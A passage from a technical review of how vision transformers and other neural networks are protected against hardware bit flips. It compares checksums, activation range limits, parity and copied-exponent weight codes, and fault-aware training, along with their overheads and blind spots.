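The four numbers in C also add up to 134, as they must if the arithmetic is correct. If a flipped bit turns the 43 into 59, the sum becomes 150, and the mismatch reveals the error.

Repairing the error takes a full checksum row and column. Multiplying (4, 6) by B gives (62, 72), which should match the column sums of C. Multiplying A by (11, 15) gives (41, 93), which should match the row sums. With the faulty 59, the first column adds up to 78 and the second row to 109. Both sums are 16 too high, so the error is where that column and row cross, and subtracting 16 restores the 43. This repair can fail when several numbers in the same row or column are wrong.

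On a real chip, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even without a fault, so the program needs a tolerance. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *FT-Transformer*, tested tolerances for 16-bit matrix products on an A100. Below 0.4, the check flagged rounding differences as faults, and above 0.5 it missed some real errors, so they chose 0.48.

### The cost for one layer of ViT-B/16

The first feed-forward step in a ViT-B/16 layer multiplies a 197-by-768 matrix of activations by a 768-by-3,072 matrix of weights, which takes 465 million MACs. The checksum row needs 768 × 3,072 more, or 2.36 million, and the checksum column needs 197 × 768, or 0.15 million. Together they add about 2.5 million MACs, or 0.5%. The program also has to add up the activations and the outputs, which raises the overhead to about 0.7% of the layer's FLOPs. It can add up the weights once in advance, because they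 don't change between pictures.

For an M-by-K matrix times a K-by-N matrix, the extra share of MACs is:

overhead = 1/M + 1/N

Checksum operations become a smaller share of the work as the matrices grow, but for a vision transformer the share depends mostly on M, the number of tokens. Doubling the network's width increases the total number of checksum operations but lowers their share only from 0.54% to 0.52%. Enlarging the image to 384 pixels, which gives 577 tokens, lowers the share to 0.21%, and processing eight 224-pixel images together lowers it to about 0.1%.

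### Why measured overhead is higher

Checksums usually add more to the running time than to the operation count, because the chip may have to move more data. With 16-bit numbers, the feed-forward step above moves about 6.2 megabytes, of which 1.2 megabytes are outputs. If the program writes the outputs to memory and reads them back to sum them, it moves 19% more data to do less than 1% more arithmetic.

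Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, measured how much fault protection slows inference on NVIDIA's T4, whose balance point is 203 FLOPs per byte. The best existing method added up the outputs before they left the chip but needed a separate GPU program for the final comparison. The method slowed a small CNN for video analysis by 17% and the much larger Wide-ResNet-50 by 5.3%.

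Their alternative has each thread, the smallest unit of parallel work on a GPU, check its own part of the product with numbers it has already loaded. This takes more arithmetic but no extra memory traffic, so it suits layers that leave the multipliers partly idle. The older method adds less overhead for layers limited by arithmetic. Kosaian and Rashmi timed both on every layer and kept the faster one, which cut the overhead to 4.6% for the small CNN and 3.5% for Wide-ResNet-50.

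They also tried duplicating the multiplications within each thread. The overhead exceeded 70% for the two largest matrices they tested, because both copies had to share the same Tensor Cores. On large matrices, checksums therefore add much less measured time than duplication, as well as far fewer operations.

However, the thread-level check misses a weight that flipped in memory, because each thread computes the weight sums from the weights it has just loaded, and the flip affects both sides of the comparison equally. Weight sums stored in advance would reveal such a flip. Kosaian and Rashmi assume that ECC protects the memory and that the control circuits are protected. They aim to detect a single wrong number per layer.

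### Checksums in vision transformers

Xue and colleagues adapted checksums to the four 8-bit vision transformers in their fault-injection study. Their method first checks a whole matrix product. If the check fails, it divides the product into blocks, checks each one and repairs only the faulty blocks. Dividing the product makes it more likely that each faulty block has only one error, which a checksum can repair. The method protects the most fragile layers first and stops adding protection when accuracy is within 2% of normal or the extra operations reach 2% of the network's total.

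With the same kind of injected faults as before, the method recovered most of the accuracy even when the unprotected networks had lost more than 50%. It did about as well as running whole layers three times but used far fewer operations. It also did better than ordinary checksums.

These gains depend on very high error rates. At a BER of 2 × 10⁻⁸, used in some of the comparisons, Swin-T would have about 1,400 bit flips per picture, assuming 8-bit results. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that at low error rates, most of the overhead comes from detection and repairs hardly matter. A working chip almost never has more than one fault per picture, so ordinary checksums would probably do as well on it. The method also sets its block sizes in advance for a given error rate, which an operator may not know.

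Attention is harder to check because softmax, which does not preserve sums, comes between its two matrix products. The usual solution splits attention into three GPU programs and computes softmax twice. Dai and colleagues instead run attention and its checks in one program. Because the exponential of a sum equals the product of the exponentials, a checksum from the first matrix product can also verify the exponentials inside softmax. For the rest of softmax, the program checks only that the total lies within its possible range.

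On an A100, this protection added an average of 13.9% to the time for attention, and the whole calculation ran 3.7 to 7.6 times as fast as with three separate programs. Limiting the values in softmax had an overhead of about 14%, compared with 31 to 63% for duplicating that step. Across four small language models, detecting errors added 4.7% to the total time, and correcting one flipped bit in every attention calculation added 9.1%. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁷, the new checksums covered 92.5% of errors, compared with 48% for ordinary ones. Dai and colleagues did not test a vision transformer or measure how much accuracy the protection recovered.

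Their checksum adds up numbers eight positions apart to suit the way Tensor Cores distribute data. It can correct several errors in one row unless their positions differ by a multiple of eight. This exception is worrying because the permanent defects that Tung and colleagues simulated often corrupted every eighth or sixteenth number. The way the program arranges its data determines whether those errors would line up with the rows in attention.

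A chip designer can also build the check into the hardware. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, designed an accelerator that checks the whole attention calculation, including softmax, with a single checksum. The checksum adds 5.3% to the chip's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use. It only detects errors, so the chip would have to repeat the calculation to correct them.

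Checking fewer layers also saves computation. In language models, *Not All Errors Are Equal* applies checksums only to matrix products whose output vectors are no wider than their inputs. This recovered most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the operations that full checksum protection would need.

### Limits on activations

A range limit is a simpler kind of protection. The developer runs the network on ordinary pictures, records the smallest and largest activations, and makes the program replace any activation outside that range. An activation of 10³⁷ might become zero or the largest recorded value. The check uses only comparisons, which take far less computation than the matrix products.

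Xue and colleagues set softmax outputs to zero if they fell outside the range from 0 to 1, and used measured limits for GELU. With these limits alone, accuracy was close to zero in three of the four networks at a high bit error rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, because the limits left most of the matrix arithmetic unprotected.

Range limits cannot detect a wrong value that falls within the normal range. In the earlier experiment with DeiT-Tiny, such errors changed 2.49% of answers. NaN ("not a number") values can also pass, because comparing a NaN with a limit always returns false, so they need a separate check.

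*Error Resilient Transformers* (Ma, Amarnath and colleagues, 2026) uses a checksum to detect errors and then a range limit to suppress abnormal values, protecting only the most fragile layers. At a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴, a translation model's performance fell almost to zero, and the method restored it to 98.8% of normal.

In *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models*, Roquet and colleagues designed a correction method called MaxiMals, for "maximum corrupted values". They tuned it to the errors that were most likely to reach a network's output in their beam tests and simulations. Ma and colleagues describe it as a change to the network's identity layers, which normally pass values on unaltered.

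MaxiMals corrected 90.7% of critical failures, with running-time overheads "as low as 5.61%". That figure is the best case among the tests, so the typical overhead must be higher, though still far below that of duplication. Tuning the method on observed faults is sensible, but it is unclear how well the same settings would work on a new chip.

### Codes in the least important weight bits

ECC needs extra memory for its check bits. Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, put this at 12.5% for memory read 64 bits at a time and 7% for 128 bits. For a camera with eight gigabytes of ordinary memory, 12.5% is another gigabyte, which costs about $24 at the September 2026 price.

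The lowest bits of a 32-bit weight barely affect its value, so a developer can use them to store an error check. Baradaran, Baradaran and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters against Bit-flip Faults*, use the lowest bit of each weight as a parity bit, set so that the weight contains an even number of 1s. If a bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, and the program replaces the weight with zero. This usually does little damage because most weights are close to zero.

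A trial of the parity check covered nine networks, the tiny, small and base versions of ViT, DeiT and Swin, which classified images into ten categories. With the check, the networks kept their accuracy at bit error rates up to about 10⁻⁵, as much as a thousand times the rate they could withstand without it.

The experiment left out flips in the top exponent bit because they often produce infinite or invalid numbers. That bit caused about 96% of failures in Bhaduri and colleagues' test. Parity would detect a single flip there, as in any other bit, but it misses two flips in the same weight. At a BER of 10⁻⁵, ViT-Base would have about a one-in-four chance of containing a weight with a flipped top exponent bit and one other flip. The real limit for the larger networks may therefore be somewhat lower than 10⁻⁵.

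Baradaran and colleagues also claim that their parity method takes less than a five-hundredth of the computing of ALBERTA, Liu and colleagues' checksum method for vision transformers. They list 125 billion extra multiplications for ALBERTA on ViT-Base, seven times as many as the network performs, but only 127 million additions. Checksums need roughly as many additions as multiplications, so the multiplication count should probably be 125 million. With that correction and the paper's conversion rates, ALBERTA would need between 0.6 and 2.4 times as much computing as parity.

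Ahmadilivani and colleagues protect only the top exponent bit of each weight. They store two copies of it in the weight's two lowest bits, and the program takes a majority vote among the three before each run. They tested ViT-Tiny and DeiT-Tiny with both 32-bit and 16-bit weights, and the random flips could also hit any ECC check bits. ECC kept accuracy high up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁵, the copied bits up to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the two methods together up to 10⁻⁴.

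ECC fails first because it can correct only one flipped bit in each line of memory. ViT-Tiny's 32-bit weights fill 2.8 million 64-bit lines. At a BER of 10⁻⁵, fewer than one of these lines would have two flipped bits on average, but at 10⁻⁴ about 73 would.

Ahmadilivani and colleagues conclude that the copied bits can remove the need for ECC in many uses. The high error rates they tested are weak support for this. At 1 FIT per million bits, a memory would have to run for over a million years without a reload to reach a BER of 10⁻⁵. At realistic rates, almost every flip is the only one in its line, so ECC corrects it whichever bit it hits. ECC also protects activations and the program, which the copied bits do not.

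The copied bits are more useful in a cheap device that has no ECC. Without protection, ViT-B/16 had an estimated rate of harmful faults of 83 FIT. If the top exponent bit causes 96% of those faults, the copies would reduce the rate to about 3 FIT.

However, one particle can flip two neighbouring bits. If it flips both copies, the vote replaces the correct exponent bit with the wrong value, and the weight becomes an enormous number. Storing neighbouring bits physically apart would avoid this. The method also can't protect 8-bit whole numbers, which have no exponent and no spare low bits. Neither code detects errors in the arithmetic.

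### Fault-aware training

Developers can also train a network to tolerate errors by corrupting its activations during training. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, did this with ResNet-44, a small CNN, using 32×32-pixel images. In each training step, the program picked a convolutional layer and corrupted a block of its output for 75% of the images. The injected errors grew larger during training. Corrupting single numbers had no benefit because it hardly changed the network's weights.

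Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also capped the network's activations at 6, moved the cap ahead of the normalization layer so that huge values could not distort it, and added a filter for NaNs. The resulting network, DieHardNet, reached 91.3% accuracy without faults, compared with 92.2% for the ordinary one. Injecting faults during training added up to 30% to the training time, but they report no increase in the time per picture.

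Injecting the same kinds of error into the finished networks lowered the ordinary network's accuracy on the ten-class task by 18.2 percentage points. The cap alone reduced this loss to 10.6 points, and moving the cap reduced it to 7.7. Fault-aware training brought it down to 5.9, so most of the improvement came from the network's design rather than the training.

The improvement was much larger when they corrupted individual GPU instructions. Critical errors fell from 10.65% of injections to 0.10%, a 106-fold reduction. On a task with 100 classes, the reduction was about sixfold.

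DieHardNet's improvement was much smaller in neutron beam tests. On an older GPU without ECC, it had 3.5 times fewer critical errors than the ordinary network. On a newer GPU, it had 2.7 times fewer with ECC on and only 1.19 times fewer with ECC off. The last difference is small enough that it could be chance. The NaN filter also used 16% more registers, which exposed more hardware to neutrons. With ECC off, harmless silent errors were 35% more frequent on the newer GPU.

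### What each method misses

| Method and study | Faults in the test | Result | Cost | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-wise checksums and range limits, Xue and colleagues | Random flips in the arithmetic of four 8-bit ViTs | Most of the lost accuracy recovered | At most 2% more operations | Several errors in one block, control-circuit faults |
| Checked attention, Dai and colleagues | Bit flips in attention calculations | 92.5% of errors covered at a BER of 10⁻⁷ | 13.9% more time for attention | Errors a multiple of eight positions apart, faults outside attention |
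| MaxiMals, Roquet and colleagues | Beam and software faults in 12 ViTs | 90.7% of critical failures corrected | 5.61% more time or higher | The other 9.3%, probably including errors of normal size |
| Parity bit, Baradaran and colleagues | Flips in 32-bit weights, except the top exponent bit | Accuracy held up to a BER of about 10⁻⁵ | No extra memory, one check of every weight | Two flips in one weight, all arithmetic errors |
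| Copied exponent bit, Ahmadilivani and colleagues | Flips in the weights of two small ViTs | Accuracy held up to a BER of 3 × 10⁻⁵ | No extra memory, one vote per weight | Flips in other bits or in two of the three copies, all arithmetic errors |
| Fault-aware training and design, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues | Injected errors and a neutron beam, on a small CNN | 1.2 to 3.5 times fewer critical errors in the beam | Up to 30% more training time, 0.9 points of accuracy | Many errors of normal size, crashes |

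The results column can't be used to rank the methods, because each study measures something different. For example, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues compare their method with earlier ones and list DieHardNet as covering 93.22% of critical errors, but that figure is the gap between critical and harmless errors within DieHardNet. Compared with the unprotected network on the same GPU, DieHardNet reduced critical errors by about 63%.

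Their list suggests that protection works less well against real faults than simulated ones. A range limit tested only with simulated single-bit flips had a coverage of 98.96%, while another, tested in a beam, had a coverage of 85.9%. Two checksum methods tested in beams had coverages of 60% and 87.5%, and slowed the networks by 57% and 23%, respectively.

### What a fair test would need

Most of these trials inject the faults that the method was designed to handle. A parity bit does well against single flips in weights, and a checksum against wrong numbers in a matrix product. Such results can be misleading. DieHardNet's improvement was 106-fold under injection but only 1.2-fold to 3.5-fold in the beam.

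A fairer test would use faults chosen independently of the method, including errors in control circuits, several bit flips caused by one particle, and permanent defects. It would run every method on the same network, chip and pictures, including some pictures that are hard for the network. It would also count false alarms, crashes and faults in the protection itself, and measure the added time and memory directly. For a method that only detects errors, the added time should include repeating the work.

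Beam time is too scarce for a comparison this large, but detailed simulation is becoming more practical. *ENFOR-SA* (Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) injects faults into an accurate hardware model of a systolic array while it runs a CNN or vision transformer, without simulating the whole run in hardware detail. The method covers temporary faults in systolic arrays, so testing protection against permanent defects or on GPUs would need other tools.

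Testing several sizes of the same design would show whether protection still works as networks grow. Among these trials, Baradaran and colleagues came closest to this by testing three sizes of three designs, and they report that larger networks were more vulnerable. But they compared networks at the same bit error rate (BER), so ViT-Base received about 15 times as many bit flips as ViT-Tiny.
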